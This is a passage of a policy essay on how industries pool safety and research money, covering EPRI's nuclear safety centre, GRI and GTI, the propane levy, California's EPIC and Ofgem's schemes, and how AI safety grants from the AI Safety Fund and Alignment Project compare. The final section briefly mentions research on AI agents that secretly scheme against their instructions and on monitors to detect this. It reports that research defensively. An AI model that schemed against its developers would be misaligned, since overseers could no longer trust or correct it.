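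NSAC expected the study to take 15 to 20 people about a year. Three would come from its own staff, about five from contractors and about ten from utilities. The utility engineers needed to know their plants but not the method. NSAC would teach them the method so that their companies could later do similar studies. The study would also cover earthquakes, fires and floods. NSAC would find the largest contributors to the risk and compare the cost of reducing each one with the benefit, but it did not plan to decide how much risk was acceptable. Duke Power would keep the event and fault trees and update them as it gained experience.

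Others adopted the method too. The regulator doubled its research on risk assessment between 1981 and 1986, while its total research budget fell by half. By about 1986, several utilities had assessed their own reactors. NSAC's training may have helped, but the National Academies describe the accident as the main reason the regulator's research moved towards more complex accidents, so some of this would probably have happened without the study.

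### GRI and the pipes that inspectors could not enter

Steel gas pipelines corrode underground, where the damage is hard to see. Operators can send an inspection device, called a pig, through the pipe, but it can't pass through a substantial part of the network because of sharp bends, some valves and changes in diameter. Even where it fits, it may miss serious faults. Edelstein testified in 2006 that existing tools could find thinning walls but had great difficulty detecting cracks running along a pipe.

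After several serious pipeline accidents, the federal government required operators to assess the condition of their long-distance lines. GRI's own list of results includes two industry standards from 2002 for this work. One covered managing pipeline integrity overall. The other covered direct assessment of corrosion, in which an operator estimates a pipe's condition from records, above-ground measurements and selected excavations. Direct assessment offered a way to check pipes that inspection pigs could not enter, although Edelstein thought the method still needed development and validation.

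In 2002 two teams also began preliminary designs for inspection robots that could travel five miles through a pipe and get past tight bends and valves. Four years later GTI, GRI's successor, was still looking for money to develop them. In 2004 it had sought $11 million a year from FERC for research on long-distance pipelines. That figure gives an idea of the cost of the wider programme, although it included work unrelated to safety.

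GRI had a more direct effect on safety in homes. In the 1980s manufacturers began to sell more efficient furnaces, in which moisture condensed and corroded the heat exchangers and vents. Gas companies looked after the meters, manufacturers made the furnaces and installers fitted the vents, so each could reasonably say that its own part was safe, and no one was responsible for the whole problem. A shared institute was well placed to work on it. GRI developed better heat exchangers and rules for designing the vents, and the National Fuel Gas Code adopted the rules. According to Edelstein, manufacturers also included GRI's installation instructions with every furnace of this type sold in the United States.

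### Were the benefits eight times the cost?

GRI claimed that its research returned about $8 in benefits for every dollar it spent. Edelstein's testimony includes the calculation, which Athanasios Bournakis of the University of Illinois at Chicago prepared for GRI in 2004. He counted 133 results that had entered commercial use in the previous five years and estimated the benefits of 81 of them. For each product, he compared the user's costs with those of the product it would otherwise have used, and multiplied the saving by the sales that vendors expected through 2008. He then divided the total by everything GRI had spent in the same five years, with both figures adjusted to 2003 values:

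$4.94 billion ÷ $619 million ≈ 8.0

The ratio ranged from 5.5 with lower sales forecasts to 9.6 with higher ones. Bournakis was cautious in counting the cost of GRI's failures and leaving out 52 of the results. But he relied on forecasts from vendors, who tend to be optimistic about their products.

He also compared the benefits with the wrong years' spending. GRI spent $530 million from 1999 to 2003, but its budget had been about $200 million a year in the first half of the 1990s, when much of the research behind these products probably took place. Five years at that rate, adjusted to 2003 in roughly the same way, would come to about $1.8 billion. The ratio would then be less than 3 to 1, which is still a good return.

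Even that assumes nobody else would have developed the same products. If a manufacturer would have introduced the same burner three years later, GRI's research was worth only the savings from those three years. GRI also shared the cost of some projects with other organisations but counted only its own share when it ranked proposals, which made jointly funded projects look better.

Few of the benefits Bournakis measured had much to do with safety. Tools for finding and producing gas accounted for nearly a third of the total, and industrial equipment for more than a quarter. One infrared burner, with expected sales of fewer than 200, accounted for about 15%. The two pipeline standards together were worth $6 million to $13 million, or about 0.2%. They may still have been important, because the study measured financial savings to the people who used each product, and a standard that prevents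 an explosion also protects people who never use it.

*R&D Project Appraisal at the Gas Research Institute* (Burnett, Silverman and Monetta, 1993) put the benefits of GRI's projects at $7 billion to $15 billion, counting both savings and increased sales. Burnett worked for GRI. Higher sales benefit gas suppliers, but not necessarily the customers who paid the research charge.

The evidence on EPRI is thinner. In 1997 members of a National Academies committee visited both institutes to look for methods the Department of Energy could use to clean up its nuclear sites. They reported that both had good records, but they relied largely on interviews with the institutes' managers and did not audit the results. The interviewer at EPRI, Edwin Zebroski, had the same name as NSAC's first director. If he was the same man, he was assessing his former employer.

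GRI brought 30% of its projects to market, while in some areas of EPRI's programme a tenth of the results soon came into wide use. These figures are not directly comparable, because a product can reach the market without selling widely and the EPRI figure did not cover its whole programme.

GAO warned Congress in 1998 that no single measure captures the results of research, and that it is hard to show early government funding caused a later success. The same is true of industry funding. Annual production of coalbed methane, natural gas from coal seams, rose from under 50 billion cubic feet in the 1980s to more than 1,600 billion by 2003. GRI's research helped, but Edelstein acknowledged that other measures, such as a tax credit, did too. NSAC's value is even harder to estimate, because its main benefit would be accidents that didn't happen.

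### Who chose the projects

Until the 1990s, EPRI's board and a committee of senior utility engineers and research directors divided the budget among broad subjects. EPRI's staff and specialist committees proposed the individual projects. According to the National Academies, the board and the senior committee usually approved them unchanged, so the specialists made most of the detailed choices. After the move to project-by-project funding, companies that paid for more research in a subject had more votes on it.

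GRI's board consisted of chief executives from its member companies. Committees of distributors, pipelines and producers below the board advised on budgets, and groups of gas company managers ranked the projects. Many of these managers had technical problems that the research might solve. In the Environment and Safety group, GRI weighted the votes so that no sector of the industry could win by sending more people. If pipeline companies sent twice as many people as producers, each pipeline vote counted half as much. Customers were not one of the sectors, so the weighting did not help them.

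State commissioners, consumer representatives and outside scientists had seats on the institutes' advisory councils, but the boards made the final decisions. NSAC also had scientific advisers, including Norman Rasmussen and Joseph Palladino, professors the regulator knew well. But the committee that supervised it had eight members, all from the industry. Its chairman, Byron Lee of Commonwealth Edison, compared the committee to a technical board of directors. FERC could reject parts of GRI's programme, but EPRI had no equivalent national regulator.

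### Research in the industry's interest

Customers sometimes paid for research that mainly served the industry. The best-documented example is GRI's project on gas-powered vehicles, which a court struck down in 1991. GRI's method for ranking projects encouraged such work. In 1997, projects still received credit for increasing gas sales or preventing the loss of sales to other fuels. Under the 1998 settlement, GRI stopped using that measure, but only for its core research.

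GRI argued that customers also gained from much of this work and that private companies would not have done it. Edelstein argued that energy efficiency sold poorly in the United States, so manufacturers had little reason to make appliances more efficient than the law required. They also preferred expensive, high-profit models to cheaper ones for poor households. This is a reasonable defence of research on better furnaces, but it doesn't explain why people who heat their homes with gas should pay to develop gas-powered cars.

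EPRI's conflict of interest concerned regulation. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed more than 200 safety requirements, which the industry found overwhelming. NSAC worked with trade groups, reactor manufacturers and others to rank the proposals by how much they would improve safety, whether they might do harm, and whether utilities could carry them out in time. The regulator also feared that steam pipes might break suddenly and damage essential equipment. NSAC and EPRI supplied evidence that the pipes would leak gradually, leaving time to shut the reactor down.

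This work could have improved safety, since 200 simultaneous demands might distract engineers from the most important ones. It also helped the utilities argue against expensive rules. In *Industry self-regulation* (1985), EPRI replied that it never negotiated with the regulator for utilities. The companies presented their own positions, and EPRI provided technical evidence. But Lee, who chaired the committee supervising NSAC, also chaired the regulatory policy committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear trade group, so the separation between research and advocacy was not very strict.

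Customers' money also paid for openly political work through the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association. *Paying for Utility Politics* (Anderson, Kasper and Pomerantz, 2017) showed that many utilities recovered their dues to the association from customers. One of the last audits by state regulators found that half of the association's spending went to advocacy, public relations, policy research and similar activities. The 2017 report lists EPRI instead among less political organisations with recognised benefits.

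### Could the industry investigate itself?

NSAC investigated two embarrassing incidents at its members' plants, and Zebroski told the regulator that NSAC had instructions "not to pull any punches". At Crystal River he offered to send a team before he knew that the utility wanted one. NSAC sent its report to every member, and a utility under investigation could not prevent this.

But its independence had limits. NSAC tried to explain what happened at Three Mile Island without blaming anyone, and relied as far as possible on instrument recordings. Zebroski said it left the psychological and political aspects to others. That made the technical analysis more reliable, but government investigators had to examine how managers and regulators had contributed to the accident.

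Some of NSAC's staff had close ties to the companies involved. James Mallay was on loan from Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, where he had once managed nuclear safety analysis. William Layman, who led NSAC's engineering work, had spent seven years at General Public Utilities, the plant's owner. These staff knew the equipment well but might have been reluctant to criticise former colleagues.

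EPRI also wanted to protect nuclear power. Its president, Floyd Culler, said in 1979 that proving reactors safe was essential to keeping nuclear power as an option. A year later Brent Barker, the editor of EPRI's magazine, wrote that the accident was "now fully understood" and had been less dangerous than it first seemed. But in 1986 the Department of Energy still planned to spend about $30 million on the clean-up, which included removing and analysing the damaged core.

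The conflict is clearest in NSAC's rules on disclosure. NSAC usually gave a report to the utility first, which let the utility prepare a response before the findings reached the newspapers. It sent the Crystal River report directly to the regulator because a company official thought this would make it look more independent, but Zebroski expected NSAC to be slower to do so in future. He pointed out that the regulator's inspectors could read any document in a utility's files, so the findings would come out eventually.

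Its lawyers believed that EPRI, as a research organisation, had no legal duty to report safety defects to the regulator. The utilities that received its reports did have that duty, but Lee admitted that they would sometimes disagree about what they had to report.

Confidentiality had advantages. Some utilities agreed to tell NSAC about incidents they did not have to report to the regulator, and they might have refused if NSAC had passed everything on. Zebroski said NSAC had to avoid looking as if it were controlled by the utilities, but also avoid looking to them like another regulator.

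Three Mile Island and Crystal River did not fully test NSAC's independence, because the public already knew about both. A harder test would be a serious fault that only the institute and one member had found. NSAC sent its reports to all members, so the other utilities would have learned of the fault, but companies with reasons to stay silent would normally have decided whether to tell the regulator.

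## Research charges that survive competition

Some research charges have survived competition. Californians still pay for research through their electricity bills, American propane buyers through the price of each gallon, and British customers through the charges for using the gas and electricity networks. Many of them can choose their energy supplier, but they cannot avoid the charge by switching.

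### A national charge on wires

Some research managers and officials suggested to GAO a compulsory national charge on all electricity to help pay for EPRI and long-term joint research. Another option was for each state to put a surcharge on retail sales. Utility managers were generally reluctant to support any new charge, but many considered the national charge fairer than letting some companies pay nothing.

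President Clinton's plan for electricity competition included a version of it. According to Morgan and Tierney, who wrote the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the plan limited the charge to a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour and would have matched money that states raised through wires charges of their own. Their own proposal, 0.033 cents to raise about $1 billion, implies sales of about 3 trillion kilowatt-hours a year. At that volume, Clinton's maximum charge would have raised:

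3 trillion kWh × $0.001 per kWh = $3 billion a year

He proposed a programme of that size, towards which a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would have paid $10 annually. The money was meant for low-income customers, energy efficiency and consumer education, as well as for developing and demonstrating new technology. The plan did not mention basic research.

Congress never adopted a national charge, so states considered their own. Massachusetts introduced a charge of 0.075 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1998, due to rise to 0.125 cents by 2002, mostly to get renewable energy built. New York considered raising $11 million over three years for research on renewables. Morgan and Tierney expected state programmes to favour quick results and local projects. They thought this would divide the money among many small efforts, even though some problems needed a few large ones.

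### California's charge

California's restructuring law provided about $62 million a year for four years to fund the Public Interest Energy Research programme. From the start, most of the money went to projects that could show results soon, in part because the state would review the programme after four years. This partly confirmed Morgan and Tierney's worry about quick results. The programme passed the review, but the authority for its charge expired at the end of 2011, and the state's utility regulator replaced the charge with the Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC).

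The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Electric Program Investment Charge Strategic Objectives* (2026) cites a law requiring every customer of an investor-owned electric utility to pay a nonbypassable charge for energy efficiency, renewable energy and research. Customers who buy power from another seller still receive it over the utility's wires, so they still pay. Municipal utilities must collect similar charges, so moving to a town served by one does little to avoid paying.

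Three utilities collect $185 million a year for EPIC and may continue until the end of 2030. They spend about a fifth of it themselves, on demonstrations of technology that is not yet on the market. The other $147 million goes to the California Energy Commission, a state agency. The utilities can't choose whether to contribute, so EPIC's income hardly depends on whether the research would benefit them or their rivals.

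In August 2026 PG&E, the largest of the three, filed its plan for the current five years (*Application of Pacific Gas and Electric Company (U 39 E) for Approval*, 2026). PG&E estimates that the plan would raise household rates by 0.002 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 20 cents a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours (*Notice of Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Rate Change Request*, 2026). The state also has a separate gas research programme of $24 million a year, according to *Highlights from 10 Years of Research and Development*, a presentation by an Energy Commission official (Ng, 2025).

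EPIC's difficulties have had little to do with competition. In 2020 the regulator renewed the programme for ten years but left the utilities out because it was unhappy with how they had run their part. A year later it let them back in on conditions. In February 2026 it extended their role to 2030 after its staff found they had made significant progress on nine of 11 criteria. San Diego's utility, which gets about $3 million a year and has one full-time employee on the programme, has questioned whether it should stay in if it can only do demonstrations.

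The California Public Utilities Commission also has trouble finding out what customers got for their money. Customers have paid for more than $2 billion of research, but evaluators in 2024 could not answer all of the regulator's questions because so much project data was missing. The Energy Commission had mostly been entering its projects in a different database. The regulator will use another evaluation in 2028 to help decide whether EPIC should continue after 2030. Administrators must return any uncommitted money to customers at the end of each five-year cycle.

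California's rules define benefits more broadly than the courts allowed FERC to in the GRI cases. Under the state's guidelines for utility research, a project should have a reasonable chance of benefiting ratepayers, but its objectives can include public safety and a better environment. The guidelines also call for little spending on projects that will probably fail, which counts against speculative research.

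Some evidence supports Morgan and Tierney's other worry, that state programmes would fragment research. Southern California Edison complained that it could not work with the national laboratories because California and the federal government both insisted on keeping certain rights over the resulting patents. The regulator thought the company had given too little detail to justify a general exemption, but it waived the patent conditions for utility projects that release their results freely. The conflict seems to have been more of a nuisance than a barrier, since the Energy Commission had already written special terms for federal partners and PG&E reported no serious problems.

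### GTI turns to the states

GTI had no such law. In 2004 it was getting $17 million a year from local gas distributors, less than a third of what GRI could commit in each of the old charge's last three years. To get more, it had to persuade state commissions to let distributors recover the cost from customers. A distributor is usually the only company with gas pipes in a given street, so it can add a research cost to its delivery charge without losing customers to a rival, even if those customers buy the gas itself from someone else.

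By April 2006 Edelstein had testified for GTI in six states: Georgia, Virginia, Kansas, Massachusetts, Tennessee and Michigan. He then asked Missouri's commission to let Atmos Energy, a distributor, pay for "gas consumer benefits" research, his term for research whose benefits go almost entirely to gas customers. That definition excluded the projects that had got GRI into trouble. Of the 14 projects he proposed, ten were about operating gas networks more safely and cheaply, and four were about equipment that burns gas. The proposals included a small detector that would distinguish leaking gas, which contains traces of ethane, from swamp gas, and a hand-held device that would use sound to find buried plastic pipes.

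Edelstein also explained why these problems mattered in Missouri. The state had about 1,300 miles of bare steel gas mains, which corrode, and over 9,000 miles of plastic ones. After 20 years of work, researchers still had no reliable way to locate plastic pipe in every kind of soil.

He had good reason to stress local conditions, because state commissions have a free-rider problem of their own. Suppose a dollar of research is worth $5 to gas customers nationally, and a state has 2% of those customers. The state's customers get back 10 cents for each dollar they put in, and the same 10 cents for each dollar other states put in. A commission that considers only its own ratepayers should refuse to fund research unless it deals with a problem that is unusually common in its state. Full cost recovery doesn't solve this, because it removes only the distributor's reason to refuse.

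Research with no special local value should do worst under this arrangement. Edelstein warned that four projects for low-income customers, including a cheap and efficient water heater that could also heat a small home, would get no funding unless commissions approved surcharges. He was asking for the money, so he had an incentive to say this, but his warning matches what we would expect from the arithmetic.

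### A charge on every gallon of propane

Propane is a closer parallel to AI because its sellers compete and no utility commission approves their prices. Pure propane has almost no smell, so companies add an odorant to help people notice leaks. The industry pays its research charge, called an assessment, on each gallon when a company adds the odorant or imports the fuel, according to LP Gas' *Propane Market Metrics* (2025).

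The Propane Education and Research Act of 1996 authorised the propane assessment, limiting the initial rate to a tenth of a cent per gallon and letting later rates rise to cover the cost of the programme. Congress let the industry decide whether to have an assessment by allowing trade organisations to hold a referendum of producers and retailers on creating a Propane Education and Research Council. Once the council existed, even sellers who did not want to pay the assessment had to.

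For 2026 the council expects $46.3 million from sales of 9.3 billion gallons, according to LP Gas' *PERC approves new strategic plan, 2026 budget, projects* (2025), a trade magazine's report. That makes the rate:

$46.3 million ÷ 9.3 billion gallons ≈ 0.5 cents per gallon

A household that burns 800 gallons of propane a year would pay about $4 if the sellers passed on the whole charge. They can probably pass on most of it, because customers can't avoid the charge by changing dealers. They would have to heat with something else. A fifth of the money goes back to the states.

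Sellers also control how the council spends the money. Two trade associations each appoint nine of its 21 members and jointly choose the other three, who represent the public. The council has to publish a draft budget for comment and send the final version to the Energy Secretary and Congress. But the Propane Education & Research Council's *Budget Plan for Calendar Year 2026* (2025) records that nobody commented, so the comment period provides little scrutiny.

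The main dispute is about advertising. In 2023 the Propane Education & Research Council planned to spend $13 million on a campaign against replacing propane with electricity, including $600,000 for social media influencers. Critics objected that the money was supposed to pay for research and safety. The council has continued to promote propane, and its new strategic plan includes expanding the fuel's market share. Its *2026 Integrated Marketing & Communications Plan* proposes spending $10.03 million, about a quarter of the roughly $39 million in the council's draft budget for that year.

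The propane council can reply that education is part of its name and its legal purpose. But advertising to new customers raises the same objection that industrial gas users made to some of GRI's research: existing customers pay for it and may then face higher prices. The council sets its assessment without a rate case, so propane customers have no similar chance to object. Making every seller pay prevented free riding, but the sellers still decide how to spend money that comes largely from their customers.

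### Collapse and recovery in Britain

Britain went further than most American states in opening its electricity industry to competition. In 1990 it broke up the state-owned board that generated and transmitted power in England and Wales, and sold the successor companies. Jamasb and Pollitt (2015) report in *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* that research spending by the main generating and transmission companies collapsed and had not recovered much when they wrote. Foreign companies had bought most of the fossil-fuel power stations, and the British subsidiaries had lost the capacity to do research.

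Research spending also fell almost to zero after 1990 at the regional companies that distribute electricity to homes, according to Ofgem's *Reports by Distribution Network Operators (DNOs) on Innovation Funding Incentive (IFI)* (2009), a summary by the energy regulator. Competition cannot directly explain this, because each distributor still had a monopoly in its region. The way the regulator limited distributors' prices is a likelier cause. A private company under a fixed price limit keeps at least part of what it saves, and research is easy to cut because doing so doesn't interrupt the electricity supply.

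Ofgem responded by letting distributors charge customers for most of the cost of research. From 2005 a distributor could spend up to 0.5% of its revenue on approved research and recover 90% of that spending, a share that would fall in steps to 70% by 2010. Spending rose from 0.08% of revenue in the scheme's first six months to 0.33%, or £12.1 million, in the year to March 2008. Ofgem (2010) reported that spending fell to £10.9 million the next year, when only one company reached the 0.5% limit.

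These figures help test the model of research funding. With a pass-through of 0.8, a company contributes only if it gains more than 20 pence from each pound it spends, far more than the 5 cents on the dollar in the example of 100 utilities. The distributors could gain that much because they mostly chose projects for their own networks and had no rivals that could use the results against them. The drop in 2008–09 came while their share of the cost was rising, as the model predicts, but one year's change is weak evidence.

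Ofgem then spent much more of customers' money. A new fund offered distributors up to £500 million for trials between 2010 and 2015, about five times the earlier annual level. For the years from 2021 to 2026, Energy Networks Association slides list £278 million in allowances for individual companies and a competitive fund of £450 million. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets the amounts for April 2026 to March 2031 at £258.5 million in allowances and about £500 million in the competitive fund:

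(£258.5 million + £500 million) ÷ 5 years ≈ £152 million a year

That covers gas networks and electricity transmission, but local electricity distributors have a separate price control. In October 2025, Ofgem gave four of those distributors another £20.7 million for the last two years of their current price control period (*RIIO-ED2 Network Innovation Allowance (NIA)*, 2025). Five had asked for a total of £41.25 million.

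Network companies collect the money through their ordinary charges. They choose the smaller projects themselves, while Ofgem, advised by independent experts, decides which larger projects get money from the competitive fund. A company normally has to contribute 10% of a larger project's cost. Ofgem can waive that for very risky projects whose benefits go to consumers, and ask for more where the company or its partners stand to profit. Adjusting the pass-through for each project avoids much of the waste that comes with full recovery, without discouraging research that no company would pay for.

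The decisions also show that the funding is vulnerable to changes in policy. Ofgem stopped companies from using their allowances for work on hydrogen heating, mixing hydrogen into the gas supply, and carbon capture. It reasoned that gas customers should not pay more for this work while the future of gas was so uncertain. Eight organisations objected, partly because research was one way to reduce that uncertainty.

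It is hard to tell how much customers have gained. Innovate UK (2026), which helps run the competitive fund, found several weaknesses in the cost-benefit estimates that projects submitted. It also found that companies had asked for less money in later rounds, perhaps because they were busy preparing their next business plans. Jamasb and Pollitt also object to the source of the money, calling the charge a regressive tax because customers pay in proportion to their energy use. They add that today's poor households may never see benefits that take decades to arrive. They would rather fund public research from general taxation.

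The recovery also did not bring back the kind of research that Britain had lost. Many of the new projects were trials of equipment that manufacturers had developed and still owned. The companies that succeeded the state monopoly had almost stopped patenting, and the extra funding did not change that.

### Why these charges lasted

All four charges apply at a point that competing sellers cannot easily avoid.

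| Charge | Where companies collect it | Money raised | Who chooses the research | How a customer could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's EPIC | The utility's wires | $185 million a year | Mostly a state agency | Leave the grid |
| GTI's funding through distributors | Local gas pipes | About $17 million in 2004 | GTI and the distributors | Stop using gas |
| Propane assessment | Where companies add odorant or import the fuel | $46.3 million expected in 2026 | A council run by the industry | Change fuel |
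| British network funding | Gas and electricity networks | About £152 million a year, excluding local electricity | Ofgem and the network companies | Leave the networks |

GRI's federal charge did not survive competition between interstate pipelines. Local distributors rarely compete with one another, so GTI could still raise some money from them after the federal charge ended.

Besides a good collection point, research funding in Britain and California needed a public authority to decide to raise the money and to keep raising it. British distributors had a good collection point throughout the 1990s but did almost no research until the regulator offered to let them pass the cost on to customers. California's first charge expired even though it was nonbypassable.

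A clear counterexample would be a group of competing companies that paid for open, shared research for years without a levy or regulated customers. EPRI comes close, but it withholds most results from companies that don't pay, and many of its members can still recover the cost from captive customers. Jamasb and Pollitt mention a £16 million electric bus trial in Milton Keynes, led by the engineering firm Arup and the trading company Mitsui, which had no dedicated research fund. Private partners supplied the bus and its chargers, a local bus company ran it, and the city council helped with the research. But this was a single project, and the partners were testing a service they could later sell. Jamasb and Pollitt think such ventures may be possible only where it is easy to get everyone to agree.

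A good deal of private research survived competition. *Electricity Sector Liberalisation and Innovation* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2009) cites European figures showing that electricity companies' research spending fell from €3.8 billion in 1985 to €1.1 billion in 2004, adjusted for inflation, while equipment manufacturers' spending stayed at about €7.9 billion. Manufacturers can patent a better turbine and sell it. The paper also describes a study by Calderini and Garrone of 17 former telephone monopolies in Europe, which took out more patents and published fewer scientific papers after their markets opened.

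## How AI safety research is pooled today

AI developers pay no research charge like those on electricity, gas or propane. Some contribute voluntarily to two funds for outside researchers, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Together the funds have raised about $46 million since 2023, part of it from governments and philanthropists. The American propane council expects to collect about that much in 2026 alone.

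### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, and in October 2023 they backed a fund for independent research on the risks of the most capable models. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the fund at more than $10 million. The Packard and McGovern foundations, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the private donor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The Forum doesn't break down the total by contributor, so the four companies may have paid much less than $10 million.

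That is a little over $3 million a year over three years. After Three Mile Island, the investor-owned utilities alone hoped to give EPRI's new safety centre $7.5 million for 1980, or about $29 million in 2024 dollars.

The fund has made two rounds of grants, the first of which began in April 2024. For the second, it asked for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and received more than 100. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, dated December 2025, names 11 recipients, which together received more than $5 million. Many of them are developing tests. SecureBio is measuring whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in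 which an AI agent secretly works against its instructions. The monitors do this without looking inside the model.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists Amazon and Meta as members of the Forum, so an association of six large AI companies now runs a fund that pays people to look for faults in its members' products. EPRI's safety centre had the same weakness. The second round includes research that could embarrass developers, but the fund asked for those proposals while Meridian was still in charge.

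The Forum plans to spend the remaining money, probably less than $5 million after the second round, on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the second and larger fund, the Alignment Project. The project launched in 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), bringing the total to more than £27 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI's grant is about a fifth of that total and nearly half of the growth since the launch. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirms the total and reports that Microsoft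 also contributed, but doesn't give an amount.

The other backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, philanthropies, venture investors, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Some of the support is computing power, offered by Anthropic and Amazon, rather than cash. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the launch that researchers could get up to £5 million in cloud credits. The private investors can also fund companies that sell alignment products, and these companies' results may not be open to everyone.

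The fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average was about £450,000 per project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. The subjects include computational complexity, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science, which are further from commercial products than most of the AI Safety Fund's tests.

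OpenAI's grant gave it no say over the projects. The institute had already reviewed many proposals, and the extra money let it fund more of them. This separates funders from the choice of projects more clearly than EPRI or GRI did. The separation is incomplete because the expert advisers include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and a researcher at Google DeepMind, but they serve alongside academics and the head of an independent research organisation.

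The fund's weakness is that nobody has promised to add money once it is spent. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. The project's website later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers with an Alignment Project grant can't count on being able to apply for another, whereas GRI could plan five years ahead because its pipelines owed it a fixed sum each year.

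### Small sums beside the developers' own budgets

Comparisons between these amounts and developers' own safety spending are largely guesswork. OpenAI described its own investment in alignment and safety as heavy when it announced its grant, but gave no figure.

Published research offers a rough substitute. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Suppose each paper cost as much as an average Alignment Project grant, about $600,000:

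80 papers × $600,000 ÷ 2.6 years ≈ $18 million a year

That estimate is more than five times what the AI Safety Fund has had each year, and it is probably far too low. Company researchers are expensive, their experiments can use a lot of computing power, and much of their work stays unpublished. The companies have also grown since 2024. Their actual spending on safety in 2026 could be many times higher, but this method can't determine how much higher.

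Better accounting would not remove all of the uncertainty because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, no clear line separates research that makes a model safer from research that makes it more capable. A company that wanted to report a large safety budget could count a lot of ordinary product work as safety research.

Both funds are small compared with spending on capabilities. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues already described models that took tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing to train. The Alignment Project's total funding would have paid for about one of them. Felstead cites a 2025 news report that Meta hired an engineer from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million, over four times what the two funds combined have raised.

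In February 2026 DIGIT compared the Alignment Project's £27 million with a deal that would value OpenAI at $850 billion. A company's valuation is a poor guide to its budget for the year, but even if OpenAI's annual revenue were only 1% of that valuation, or $8.5 billion, its grant to the project would be less than 0.1% of revenue. American utilities spent an average of 0.3% of revenue on research in 1994, which critics thought was far too little. The utilities' figure covers all their research, while OpenAI's grant excludes its internal work, so the comparison only shows how little goes into the shared fund.

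### Which results a company gains by sharing

The model from the first section may explain why. A developer has no guarantee that its customers will cover a voluntary grant, so its pass-through is close to zero. It therefore contributes only if b − r, its own gain from each dollar it gives minus its loss to rivals, is more than 1.

Research that also improves products can easily pass that test as long as the company keeps the results. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Suppose a dollar of such research earns a company $1.50 if it keeps the method to itself, but rivals would take 60 cents of that if they could use it too. The company gains 50 cents by keeping the method private and loses 10 cents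 by sharing it. A shared fund doesn't need to pay for this kind of work, because its money would mostly replace what companies would have spent anyway.

Once a company has paid for research, that cost no longer matters in deciding whether to share the results. The company should share a result if the benefit of others knowing it exceeds what the company would lose to rivals and attackers. The table applies this test to several kinds of result.

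| Result | Effect of sharing on the company | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| A test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons | Makes an accident elsewhere less likely, and costs few sales | Share, perhaps without the details that would help attackers |
| Signs that a foreign company is copying a model through fake accounts | Each developer sees only part of the pattern | Share with rivals privately |
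| A training method that makes a model both safer and more useful | Rivals' products improve | Keep |
| Details of how a safeguard works | Attackers learn how to avoid it | Keep, or share privately |
| Theory that may matter in ten years | Very little either way | Publish, but seldom do the work |

The first row describes a situation like that of the nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, when each gained from safer reactors elsewhere. There are some signs of the same shared interest in AI. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Felstead notes that they tested only models that were already public, which limited how much harm the tests could prevent. The Forum's members also signed an agreement that year to exchange safety information, but have released few details of how it works.

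Companies that profit from AI in general have more reason to share. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others announced an Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Nvidia can sell chips to whichever developer succeeds, so it loses little if a free tool helps all of them.

The papers that Delaney and colleagues counted broadly match companies' incentives. Work on human feedback made up 39% of them, and work on understanding the inside of models another 24%. In one paper, researchers deliberately built a misbehaving model to study it. No papers covered the dangers of several AI systems interacting, or how to use a model safely when it may be working against its developer. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to study three subjects: deliberately misbehaving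 models, interacting systems, and designs that are safe from the start. Their count stops in July 2024 and leaves out unpublished work, so the companies' current priorities may differ.

The two funds seem to spend money on the topics the companies had published least about. Two of the AI Safety Fund's 11 newer grants are for research on systems of several interacting AI agents, and Apollo's monitors are meant for models that may be untrustworthy. Two of the Alignment Project's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise it for pursuing mathematical guarantees, which are a form of safety by design. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are often at least as good at theory and at ideas that don't fit a company's plans.

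That explains why outsiders should do the work, but not why OpenAI paid for some of it. OpenAI may want the results for reasons other than profit. A grant can also improve a company's reputation, which Delaney and colleagues list as one of three business reasons for safety research, along with regulation and more useful products. The company gets that benefit even if the research fails, and rivals can't copy it. But a second $7.5 million would probably improve OpenAI's reputation less than the first, so this motive is more likely to produce occasional grants than a large, permanent budget.

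### What antitrust law allows

Developers also say they do so little together because they fear breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, so a court will not consider the companies' reasons. For most other agreements, a court uses the rule of reason and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

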